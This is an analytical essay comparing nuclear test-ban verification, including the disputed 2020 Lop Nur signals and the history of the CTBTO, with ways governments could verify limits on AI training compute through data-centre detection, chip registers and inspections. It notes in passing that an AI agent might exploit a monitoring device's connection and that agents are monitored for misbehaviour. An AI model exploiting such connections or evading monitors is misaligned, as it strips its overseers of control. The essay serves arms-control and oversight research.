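On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a muffled nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in the western desert. The CTBTO replied the same day that its stations had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion.

On 17 February his deputy, Christopher Yeaw, put the event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude at 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports. The CTBTO then confirmed that its system had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. It said that both were far below the 500-tonne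 limit and that the data alone could not show their cause.

The CTBTO's two statements can both be true, because a station can record a signal too faint for anyone to identify. But Osugi notes that the organisation did not explain why it mentioned the signals only in the second.

China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to create an excuse for resuming American tests (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*).

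Under the Semipalatinsk formula, a magnitude of 2.75 could correspond to very different yields, depending on how much the explosion was muffled. An unmuffled explosion would have a yield of about 5 tonnes, within the range of 3 to 15 tonnes that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, calculated. If a tunnel had weakened the signal 5 to 10 times, the yield would be roughly 50 to 120 tonnes. If it had weakened the signal by the full factor of 70, the yield would be about 1.6 kilotons. These figures are rough because magnitudes typically scatter by at least 0.3 units, and an error of 0.3 units changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 2.5.

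The other public evidence is weak. The signals came from one IMS station, which Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies as PS23 in Kazakhstan. It lies about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur. NORSAR said that data from one station could not fix the exact location and that the events might have been small earthquakes. The CTBTO published approximate positions more than 100 kilometres from the test site. As of March 2026, nobody had announced finding radioactive traces.

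Two independent searches were also inconclusive. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing in the images to support or disprove the accusation. Kitov searched three days of IMS data for faint signals resembling past events in the region. His software proposed 30 events, 29 of which were missing from the official list. Most occurred during working hours and in places with known activity, which suggests mining. He did not identify any of them as a nuclear test.

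The United States may have unpublished evidence. If the treaty were in force, the United States could request an on-site inspection, and inspectors could look for radioactive traces near the source of the signals.

The NNSA set off a chemical explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026, mainly to get better at recognising muffled tests. The team used tracer substances as well as explosives in P Tunnel, recorded ground motion, air pressure and electromagnetic signals, and sampled the gases. An earlier blast in the same tunnel, in October 2023, had the force of 16.3 tons of TNT, and seismometers recorded it at least 250 kilometres away, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions*. Chemical explosives are a reasonable substitute for nuclear ones here, because Khalturin and colleagues found no systematic difference in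 how strongly the two can shake the ground.

The Nevada results may help the United States judge a faint signal, but other governments would still have to decide whether to believe its judgement. The IMS avoids that problem for explosions above 500 tonnes by giving everyone the same data.

### Two training runs of different sizes

A government monitoring AI training would have to detect the building that houses the chips (the data centre), count the chips, and find out what they are computing. A satellite image may show the building without revealing much about what the chips are computing.

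Suppose that each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The power figure is close to the 1.3 kilowatts implied by Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Then

days of training = total FLOP ÷ (chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400),

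where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

| Training run | Chips | Duration | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 30,000 | 96 days | 42 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 29 days | 1.4 megawatts |

The larger run uses about as much electricity as 35,000 American homes, and the smaller one about as much as 1,200. Either developer could use fewer chips for longer, so total FLOP does not by itself determine how easy the run is to detect. A nuclear tester cannot spread out an explosion in this way, because the energy is released all at once.

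### Can outsiders see the data centre?

Satellite images would probably show the site of the larger run. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that outsiders can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them. The most useful clue is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs a large cooling plant, which few buildings of that size have.

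Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. A data centre with about 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air-conditioning units.

The 10-megawatt figure rests on one small open study that used software to look for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this does not establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the study did not test deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

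Electricity records are a second way to look for a large training run. A data centre tends to draw a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. A utility could easily notice a load of 42 megawatts, but would then have to rule out other steady users, such as factories and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and many more have about the capacity the smaller run needs.

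Power use is therefore better for identifying suspicious sites than for proving a violation. Scher and colleagues suggest using it that way, with inspectors visiting any site with unexplained consumption. They add that governments may share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. But a foreign government cannot get utility records without cooperation, and Scher and Thiergart note that a state could generate its own power off the public grid. The reactors on some aircraft carriers, for example, could supply a cluster of 100,000 chips.

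A visible data centre is also no evidence of wrongdoing, because thousands of organisations run large computers lawfully, whereas almost nobody has a lawful reason to set off an underground explosion with the signature of a nuclear test.

### Can outsiders count the chips?

Chip accounting, which means keeping and checking records of where advanced AI chips are and who holds them, starts from a better position than a search for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown holders.

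Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research could trace many of the remaining chips but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were as fast as the chips in the example, they could equip about 33 clusters of 30,000 chips each. Most are probably spread among many owners, so this figure is an upper limit on how many such clusters could be hidden and isn't evidence that any are.

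Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers about 15% of the chips, though its researchers looked only for large sites.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and track it to a registered data centre. China makes its own AI chips, so the system would also need access to Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex.

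If factory tracking worked, the hidden stock of chips could only shrink, as old ones failed or became obsolete. Inspectors would then face their hardest search at the start of an agreement, when they would have to find the chips that companies and governments already owned.

Detecting a large training run is more like controlling uranium and plutonium than like monitoring a test ban. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the IAEA's older system concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, and Baker found no known major failure in the version with the widest powers. A register of AI chips would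 have the same weakness as the older system if inspectors could visit only the registered sites.

### Can outsiders know what the chips are computing?

The public learned of OpenAI's October restart only when the company announced it, which suggests that people without access can't detect a large training run. The company's data centres also serve customers, and a satellite image can't show whether a chip is doing that or training a model.

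Inspectors inside the data center could get better evidence of training by metering the power supply and network cables. When thousands of chips train one model together, they exchange results constantly, and their power use tends to rise and fall in step. Answering customers' questions involves many separate tasks, and demand varies with the time of day. An operator who knew what the inspectors were looking for might disguise these patterns, so the measurements would work better alongside other checks.

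#### Records kept on the chip

The chips themselves could keep a record of training. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is training. The developer would later give inspectors an account of the whole run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the calculation to check that the results matched the snapshots.

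Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a forbidden run used a share *p* of the registered chips and inspectors chose *n* chips at random, their chance of picking at least one that took part would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a run uses 30,000 of a million registered chips, *p* is 0.03, and a random sample of 100 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one from the run. The calculation assumes that nobody can alter the records. It also excludes unregistered chips, which inspectors cannot sample.

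Chips with trustworthy records of this kind are not yet in general use. Scher and colleagues therefore propose starting with inspectors who have continuous physical access and moving to checks built into the chips as those checks become reliable. Older chips may never have the necessary security. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether outside measurements could cover all of them.

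#### Inspectors in the building

An inspector can count the chips, install cameras and compare the declared work with what the equipment is doing. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that inspectors also compare the building with its plans, as IAEA inspectors do, to check that no hidden room contains more chips. They would also allow visits to suspicious undeclared sites, chosen with the help of tips. Scher and Thiergart include spies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff among the methods that governments could have ready in less than a year.

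Companies will worry that inspectors could steal their models or methods. Baker argues that states accepted similar risks in nuclear arms control, when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their weapons bases were. But he thinks engineers must first develop ways to check AI chips without revealing the data and software on them.

If doubts remain, the inspectors can have the power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as reliable even where finer checks fail. So a total halt at a known site is much easier to verify than a limit that lets the chips keep serving customers. But a total halt also stops people from using existing models, and most proposals are designed to preserve that use.

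### What detection implies for a threshold

Reversing the second example shows how large a run might escape notice. Suppose satellite images reveal every site above 10 megawatts. A site just below that level could hold about 7,100 chips, which would need 405 days to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, 41 days for 10²⁵ and four days for 10²⁴.

Governments could therefore check a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP largely from outside, at least against a developer using one site and making little effort to hide the run. Few developers would want to spend more than a year on a run, because the model would probably be outdated by the time it was finished. But the limit would still permit runs about five times the estimated size of GPT-4's training run in 2022.

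A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in MIRI's draft treaty, is far stricter, and enforcing it would require knowing about nearly every group of chips. A developer could reach it in a year with about 80 chips, which draw roughly 110 kilowatts. Scher and colleagues would therefore also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Sixteen chips would take almost five years to reach the limit.

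Other proposals set the ceiling as high as 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size over 96 days would need 300,000 chips and 420 megawatts of power, so outsiders would find the site easily. It is unclear whether a ceiling that high would prevent anything dangerous.

Monitors of AI training do have more time to act than monitors of nuclear tests. An explosion is over before any station records it, so detection can only expose the tester. A training run lasting 96 days leaves time to find the site, demand an explanation and have the run stopped. But inspectors would need a right of access to use that time, and nobody has yet given them one.

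### How better algorithms lower the threshold

As training methods improve, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model, whereas the relationship between an explosion's yield and its seismic signal stays the same over the years.

Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in predicting text had been falling almost threefold a year, with wide uncertainty. Progress could be faster, particularly if AI systems take over more of the research. The table compares a threefold and an assumed sixfold annual improvement for a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. In the last two rows, the length of the training run is fixed at 96 days.

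| | Today | After three years at 3× a year | After three years at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | None | 27 times | 216 times |
| FLOP needed | 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Chips | 30,000 | About 1,100 | About 140 |
| Power | 42 megawatts | 1.6 megawatts | 0.2 megawatts |

At the lower rate, a run that outsiders could detect from orbit shrinks in three years to one they would probably miss. At the higher rate, it also falls below the draft treaty's main ceiling. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or fourfold over three years, which would cut the power in the last two columns to about 0.4 and 0.05 megawatts.

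The training runs for some capable models are already small enough to be hard to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and they describe it as near the frontier of that year. At the speed assumed here, 1,000 chips would finish such a run in about 116 days and draw 1.4 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of verification to fail as smaller training runs became dangerous. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would be less affected, since neither depends on the size of a building. Regulators who expected rapid progress could set the limit low enough at the start to allow for it becoming less strict in effect, or they could lower it repeatedly and inspect more sites each time.

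Regulators might also try to slow progress in training efficiency. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into more efficient training, as governments already restrict some research on nuclear and chemical weapons. Compliance would be harder to check than with a limit on training runs, because much of the research consists of small experiments and ideas that people can carry in their heads. A training limit would probably slow this research anyway by ruling out large experiments, but nobody has measured by how much.

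The smallest useful AI training run is shrinking towards a size that outsiders cannot detect. Nuclear monitoring has not had this problem. Experienced nuclear powers would probably need explosions of more than a kiloton to develop substantially new weapons, and the International Monitoring System can still identify explosions that large unless somebody muffles them.

### What a count of training FLOP leaves out

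Even with perfect access, inspectors would have to decide what counts as one training run. Google has already trained a single model across several data centres. Such a run has no single conspicuous site, and methods that need less communication between chips would make it practical to use smaller data centres that are farther apart. A developer might also improve an existing model in stages. A limit would have to apply to the total computation across all sites and stages, or a developer could exceed it while keeping each part within it.

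Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, makes training computation harder to count. Producing the attempts takes the same kind of computation as answering customers, so much of an RL run can look like ordinary use to someone reading the meters. The total also depends on what the rule counts as training. If nine-tenths of the computation went into attempts, a rule that counted only the adjustments to the model's parameters would include just a tenth of it.

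Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer in use. As a rule of thumb, a model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it produces. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and about a hundred times as much if it first works through 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The longer process may solve a problem that the shorter one could not, but neither adds to the training total. If the developer then trains another model on the best answers, the count includes that training but not the compute used to produce the answers.

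A cap on the number of chips outside inspected sites avoids some of these disputes, because training, practice attempts and long answers all need chips. At the level MIRI's researchers propose, the cap would also bring many universities and ordinary companies under inspection.

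## Building verification before an agreement takes effect

Checking a limit on AI training would take trained inspectors, tested equipment and a right of access to data centres. Governments once lacked the equivalents for a nuclear test ban too, and began work on them twenty years before the treaty was ready to sign.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out how to monitor a test ban. They considered a network, which nobody ever built, of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers. It would have identified nine out of ten earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to investigate the rest. Soviet scientists expected about 20 such cases a year, while American scientists expected about 100.

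Experts went on meeting occasionally until 1973. In *The GSE Story* (2025), the Italian seismologist Rodolfo Console recounts that two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left the last of these meetings convinced that such gatherings would never produce a working system. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts.

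The group had to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would process their data. Its members could do this without agreeing on whether to ban tests. Scientists from 27 countries took part in the first year, including the United States, the Soviet Union, and two countries that never signed the treaty this work made possible, India and Pakistan.

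The group tested its ideas in a series of trials, each more demanding than the one before:

| Trial | What the stations sent | How they sent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Short reports giving the time and strength of each signal | Telex, over the network that weather services used |
| 1984 | The same reports, in the first worldwide test | The weather network, now in regular use |
| 1991 | Reports and full recordings | High-speed links, including satellites, carrying about 3 megabytes a day |
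| 1995–2000 | Continuous data, later also from sound and radioactivity sensors | Direct links to one prototype data centre near Washington |

Natural earthquakes supplied most of the test signals, so the group could try out the system without anyone exploding a bomb. The last trial began full operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, wrote that seismic monitoring was by then the most developed of the four methods in the planned network, largely because of the group's work.

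More than 50 countries took part in that trial. By February 2000 the prototype centre had listed 99,212 events, about 50 a day. Its engineers then passed the software to the new organisation in Vienna in stages, finishing in 2002. Many of the group's members also moved there as staff or national delegates.

Opponents of a ban could join this work with little political risk. The United States took part in the 1984 trial even though the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing. But the trials alone did not bring a ban any closer. The group had been preparing for almost eighteen years when the end of the Cold War led to treaty negotiations.

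### The joint experiments of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union also had a more immediate dispute over how to measure an explosion. This was partly why the US Senate had not approved the 150-kiloton limit that the two governments had signed in 1974.

Soviet officials preferred to measure yield with distant seismometers, which required no visits. American officials said this method could be wrong by as much as 100%. They wanted to run a cable down a hole a few metres from the bomb. The explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it shortens shows the strength of the shock wave and therefore the yield. Installing the cable would bring foreign technicians to the most secret part of a test site.

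In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods on one explosion in each country. The United States fired its device in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes the preparations. The Nevada explosion cost $25 million and served only as a demonstration. Forty-five Soviet staff worked at the site, and the United States carried out six other underground tests while they were there.

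A 105-page agreement governed what each team could see and touch. Americans could not enter the Soviet trailer camp without an invitation, and armed guards protected the cables near the bomb. The host could search the visitors' belongings, and in July Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates that three departing Americans had packed. The experiment went ahead after the State Department called the incident a misunderstanding and said the three would not return.

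Each government also gave the other the yields of five earlier explosions and rock samples from its test areas, which allowed seismologists to correct their formulas for the local geology. In a statement on 14 September, the White House claimed that the experiments had shown the cable method to be effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The second explosion took place that same day, so the White House almost certainly made the claim before a full analysis was complete.

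The experiments still achieved their political purpose. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, they enabled the two governments to agree on verification rules, and the 1974 treaty entered into force in 1990. Both governments already wanted a deal by then, but the experiments removed a technical objection that might otherwise have blocked it.

### A network without a treaty in force

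Signatories of the CTBT created the Preparatory Commission on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature. Its staff started work in Vienna on 17 March 1997. By the end of 2025 they had certified 293 of the 321 planned monitoring stations and 14 of the 16 laboratories, or 91% of the network, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The last tenth is proving slow to complete. The commission certified only one more station in 2025, in China, and had not started on 13 others. Of the 89 countries that host facilities, 50 have signed an agreement with the commission on matters such as customs and taxes. Without such an agreement, a replacement part can get stuck at the border.

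The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) gives the most detailed account of costs. The organisation had 340 staff from 92 countries in July 2025 and a budget of $139 million for the year. Between 1997 and 2025 it had about $3.15 billion available, an average of about $108 million a year. Only about 18% of that went on installing and upgrading stations, and most of the rest went on running the system, analysing its data and preparing for inspections.

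Governments will have to pay operating costs for as long as they want the network. Some equipment is now past its useful life, and in 2024 the main seismic stations delivered about 88% of the data they should have. Member states nevertheless froze the budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027, so inflation will reduce what it buys.

#### Why states that had not ratified still took part

The treaty requires its verification system to be ready on the day the treaty takes effect, so work on the system has to start earlier. Baker points out that a country can place sensors on its own territory without a treaty in force. A government could therefore take part without asking its parliament to accept a ban.

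In return, every signatory receives the data, whether or not it has ratified the treaty. The centre in Vienna distributes about 14 terabytes a year and supplies software for analysing them, so a small country can check an American or Chinese accusation for itself. The United States has its own sensors and satellites, but it gains from stations inside Russia and China. Many of the seismic stations are also useful for studying earthquakes, which helps explain why host countries pay to maintain the 120 auxiliary stations.

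Even the George W. Bush administration, which opposed ratification and in 2001 stopped funding work on inspections, kept funding the monitoring network. The United States has since donated analysis software that the commission uses as the basis for its own.

Russia completed its 32 facilities just after withdrawing its ratification, and it is still taking part. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, visited the last of them in early 2026 and told Kommersant that Russia runs its stations and sends their data to Vienna. Russia can keep the stations open partly because they can't stop it from testing.

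### What had to wait for the treaty

The commission can only rehearse on-site inspections. It has held full-scale exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in November 2026, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The Namibia exercise was originally due in 2025. A smaller exercise in Hungary in 2024 tested much of the equipment. Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024) describes 40 stand-in inspectors and their support staff using nearly 100 tonnes of it to search 382 square kilometres.

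About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, went to Namibia. Planners had placed false evidence in the desert without using any nuclear material. One team played the inspectors, another played the government under inspection, and others played the countries that had requested the inspection. Floyd told Kommersant that such an exercise exposes problems nobody foresees when planning on paper.

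An inspection exercise can't reproduce how a government would behave if it had something to hide and a lot to lose. It also leaves out the political decision to inspect. Under the treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve an inspection, and that council does not exist yet.

The missing powers matter most for small explosions. The designers wanted the network to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and it can now detect 500, but Floyd says it will never detect explosions close to zero. For those, the treaty relies on governments demanding explanations from each other and then, if necessary, on inspectors. The dispute over the faint signals near Lop Nur in 2020 is a case where the network isn't enough and those powers aren't available.

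Even when fully established, the organisation would leave its member states to judge suspected tests. This made the system easier to build early, because countries could pay for sensors without giving officials in Vienna the power to rule against them.

### Baker's two preparations

Mauricio Baker studied this history in 2023 to see whether governments could verify limits on AI. He did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He considered only training that uses thousands of specialised chips, and assumed that the chips would record evidence of what they computed.

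Baker first listed the objections that governments had raised to nuclear inspections. Three seemed likely to return in an AI agreement: that inspections would expose secrets, cost too much, and lack legal authority and precedent. He then called a difficulty manageable if some nuclear verification system had faced an equal or greater one and had still won acceptance and worked.

He concluded that all three could become manageable if governments and companies made two preparations:

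1. They would develop secure and affordable ways to check AI chips without revealing the data and software on them.
2. They would set up a first verification system, incomplete but easy to extend, with legal powers that could grow when the political will appeared.

Baker draws on missile inspections under New START, in which American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. International inspectors have also worked close to secret centrifuges, using cameras that could not transmit live pictures. These precautions let inspectors answer one question without learning much else.

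The second preparation, which Baker proposes because of how nuclear inspections grew, is to write flexible powers into an AI verification system from the start. The IAEA began with research reactors, extended its checks to all declared nuclear facilities and later gained powers to look for secret ones. American and Soviet inspectors visited bases for medium-range missiles before bases for long-range ones. Changes that an IAEA vote could approve, such as new instruments, spread faster than changes that each country had to ratify.

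Iraq's secret weapons programme shows the danger of starting with an incomplete verification system. Governments strengthened the inspection rules only after a war had exposed the programme, though they still had time to correct the mistake. MIRI's researchers think one dangerous training run could be irreversible, so they would not accept a system that governments fix only after a failure of that kind. Baker's second preparation works best if governments extend the system before they rely on it for anything vital.

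His test of what is manageable is also generous. He takes each difficulty separately and finds a nuclear system that handled it. The IAEA protected commercial secrets, and the missile treaties opened military bases to inspectors. An AI agreement might have to do both in the same building, for competing companies and for governments that fear attack.

#### How the argument has held up

Baker's plan depended on special features in the chips. In 2023 this looked like its weakest part, but later work has made it less important. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. In a report the same year, Baker and several colleagues described six largely independent layers of checks. Some use chips with built-in security, others use separate monitoring devices,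 and the rest rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes.

These layers would make cheating harder, since a developer who defeated one would still face the others. The work by Baker and his colleagues makes verification look achievable, but they acknowledged that some of the technology did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to defeat it. The methods that Scher and Thiergart consider feasible within a year rely mainly on people, so a quick agreement would start with the more intrusive checks, before engineers had finished the ones that protect secrets best.

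Cost looks less worrying than secrecy. Baker estimated that inspecting AI data centres would cost less than nuclear inspections, or very roughly the same. His estimate left out the cost of building new features into chips and any computing those features used, which he thought research could reduce. OpenAI estimates that its new internal monitoring needs about a fifth more computing, which suggests that the chip features could also use a lot. However, OpenAI is trying to catch agents misbehaving, which is harder than confirming that nobody is carrying out a large training run.

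His premise that dangerous training needs thousands of chips has held up least well. It was still true for most frontier models in 2026, but it may become false within a few years as computing requirements fall.

Political interest in AI security has grown since 2023, when Baker warned that governments cared too little about it to accept burdensome checks. The American and Chinese governments now have a formal dialogue on AI security, but they have not agreed to verify anything.

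### What could start without an AI treaty

Several useful steps require no treaty, just as installing seismometers required none. The costs in the table are rough estimates based on a rental price of $3 an hour per AI chip.

| Step | Who could start | How ready it is | Rough cost | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chip makers, cloud companies, or governments through export licences | Sales records exist; nobody has combined them worldwide | $40 million for a first physical count | Who holds the chips and where |
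| Joint technical trials | Universities or national AI institutes | Methods exist on paper and in small experiments | $2 million in computing for a month with 1,000 chips | How often a method misses a training run or raises a false alarm |
| Embedded evaluators | AI companies | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them | $20 million a year for 50 people | Whether one company keeps its own promises |
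| Pilot inspections | Two friendly governments and a willing data centre | Simple counting and cameras are ready; chip checks are not | Under $1 million for a small team, plus about $2 million for each day that 30,000 chips stand idle | How much access inspectors need and what they disrupt |

#### Chip registers

Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier chips. If each server held eight chips and took ten minutes to check, a full count for a register would take about 420,000 hours, or some 250 people working for a year. At $150,000 a person, the labor would cost just under $40 million. Travel would add to that, and inspectors would first have to find the servers.

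A register could begin with new chips, which pass through a few factories, and add older ones later. It would also have uses unrelated to a treaty, much as seismic data help earthquake researchers. Owners could trace stolen equipment, and the United States could enforce its export restrictions more easily. The second use might deter China from joining, so a register acceptable to both countries would probably have to keep its records from the officials who enforce those restrictions.

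For later inspectors, a register would mainly be a list of places to visit and an indication of how many chips were missing.

#### Joint trials

A trial could copy the structure of the 1988 experiments. One team would run training and ordinary customer work on a cluster, following a secret schedule, and try to disguise the training. A second team would read only the meters on the power supply and network cables, then say when training took place. The teams would then compare their records and swap roles.

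In a month, 1,000 chips could complete a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. The computing would cost less than a tenth of what the Nevada explosion did in 1988, before adjusting for inflation. Published results would give diplomats an error rate to argue about, which they currently lack for most of these methods.

Private groups could run verification experiments before governments do. Before the official experiments of 1988, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, recruited university seismologists to work with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. They set off conventional explosions in both countries and recorded them from hundreds of kilometres away. American and Chinese computer scientists could run similar experiments with rented chips and a freely available model, if both governments allowed it.

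#### Embedded evaluators

The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could start soonest. With access to the computing clusters' records, they could have confirmed OpenAI's 11-day pause while it was happening.

The estimate of $20 million assumes five evaluators at each of ten developers, at $400,000 per evaluator. Their findings would be more convincing at home than abroad, because a Chinese official has little reason to trust an American evaluator whom an American company admitted to its offices. Evaluators from several countries would help, but the companies would then worry more about espionage. A company can also ask the evaluators to leave, unless a law or contract prevents it.

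#### Pilot inspections

Two friendly governments could use one commercial data centre to rehearse the inspections proposed for an agreement. Planners could give the host a violation to hide, as in Namibia, and see whether the inspectors found it.

Staff would account for little of the cost of inspections. The main expense would be lost computing time if the owner has to stop work so that inspectors can open the machines. Pilot inspections would show which checks are possible while the chips keep running, and owners are likely to want to know this before accepting regular visits.

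A successful inspection in Britain would produce a tested procedure and some people who knew how to use it, though it would not oblige China to allow an inspection. The Group of Scientific Experts provided much the same for the test ban.

### Decades of seismology and the pace of AI

The seismologists had time to develop their network. The Group of Scientific Experts ran its first worldwide test eight years after it was created, and its prototype network was fully running eleven years after that. Their early designs did not go out of date, because the signals of an explosion stayed the same.

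AI verification has no such fixed target. If computing requirements kept falling threefold a year, they would be about 6,600 times lower after eight years, and a training run that now takes 30,000 chips for 96 days would need only five chips for the same length of time. Nobody knows whether progress can continue at that rate for that long. But a group that took as long as the seismologists to reach its first full trial might well finish with a method for finding large clusters after training had stopped requiring them.

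Parts of the work should go faster for AI. The Group of Scientific Experts began with telex machines that sent 80 bits a second, and had to wait for computers and satellite links to improve. AI researchers can rent the equipment they want to study and repeat an experiment the next day. They also need far fewer hosts to cooperate at first, since a handful of companies own most of the chips, while the nuclear monitoring stations are spread over 89 countries.

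The joint experiments are a better guide to what governments can do quickly. American and Soviet scientists first met to compare methods in July 1986. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to hold the experiments, and they set off the first explosion eight months later. However, both sides built on decades of seismic research and already had test sites, instruments and people who understood them. Governments could move as quickly on AI only if someone had already done some of the technical work.

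### Would early monitoring expose secrets?

Companies and governments may object that monitoring would reveal what they most want to protect, and that they would take this risk in a voluntary trial before getting a binding limit in return. The danger is greater than it was in 1988, because someone who copied a frontier model's files would have the model itself, whereas a Soviet technician who saw an American device could not have taken it home. A list of data centres might also help a saboteur choose targets.

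New monitoring devices would bring a risk that nuclear inspectors never faced. Several of the 2026 incidents were possible because a supposedly closed environment was connected to the internet. A device that reports to an outside inspector could create another such connection, which a hacker or an AI agent might exploit.

Baker replies that governments accepted comparable risks once they had suitable precautions. Nearly every country tells the IAEA where its nuclear power stations are. Host countries examined inspectors' equipment and escorted the inspectors throughout their visits. An IAEA report that Baker quotes found no substantiated case of inspectors leaking confidential information since 1970. Satellites can already find most large data centres, so disclosing their addresses would give away little.

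Similar precautions could protect AI companies. A monitoring device could have no network connection and store its readings on a disk, which the host would check before the disk left the building. The host could also choose the inspectors' instruments at random from a larger batch and take them apart after use. Neither precaution is perfect, and both would slow inspections down.

Early trials can avoid most of the danger by using a model that anyone can download, on a cluster that holds nothing else. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar approach in 1988, when each set aside one nuclear explosion to demonstrate verification methods. Such a trial could show that a method works, but a company would still have to decide whether to allow the method near its best model. That decision would be easiest for instruments that stay outside the computing hall, such as meters on the main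 power supply. These are most like the seismometers that countries agreed to host, which can detect an explosion hundreds of kilometres away without revealing how the bomb was made.

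## Racing before a limit begins and after it ends

Developers would see a limit on AI training coming while governments prepared it, and might hurry to finish their largest runs first. They might also advance rapidly when the limit ended, if chips and better methods had accumulated in the meantime. The nuclear powers faced four testing deadlines between 1958 and 1996. One set off a clear rush, and the others had weaker or more mixed effects.

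### Why a deadline encourages a rush

Suppose a developer expects to earn $9 billion from its next model and could finish it a year early by spending an extra $3 billion. Normally it has little reason to hurry, because it would earn roughly the same amount a year later. But if a ban starts before the model is ready, the developer loses the $9 billion. It should therefore spend the extra $3 billion if it thinks the chance of such a ban is above one in three, so a government could set off a rush by announcing a ban it will probably never impose.

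Developers gain much less from rushing to finish a model before a limit begins if the law also forbids them to use it. Nuclear negotiators could not threaten anything similar, because weapons designers would still know what they had learned from a test. An AI company would also retain what it learned from a training run, even if it had to withdraw the model.

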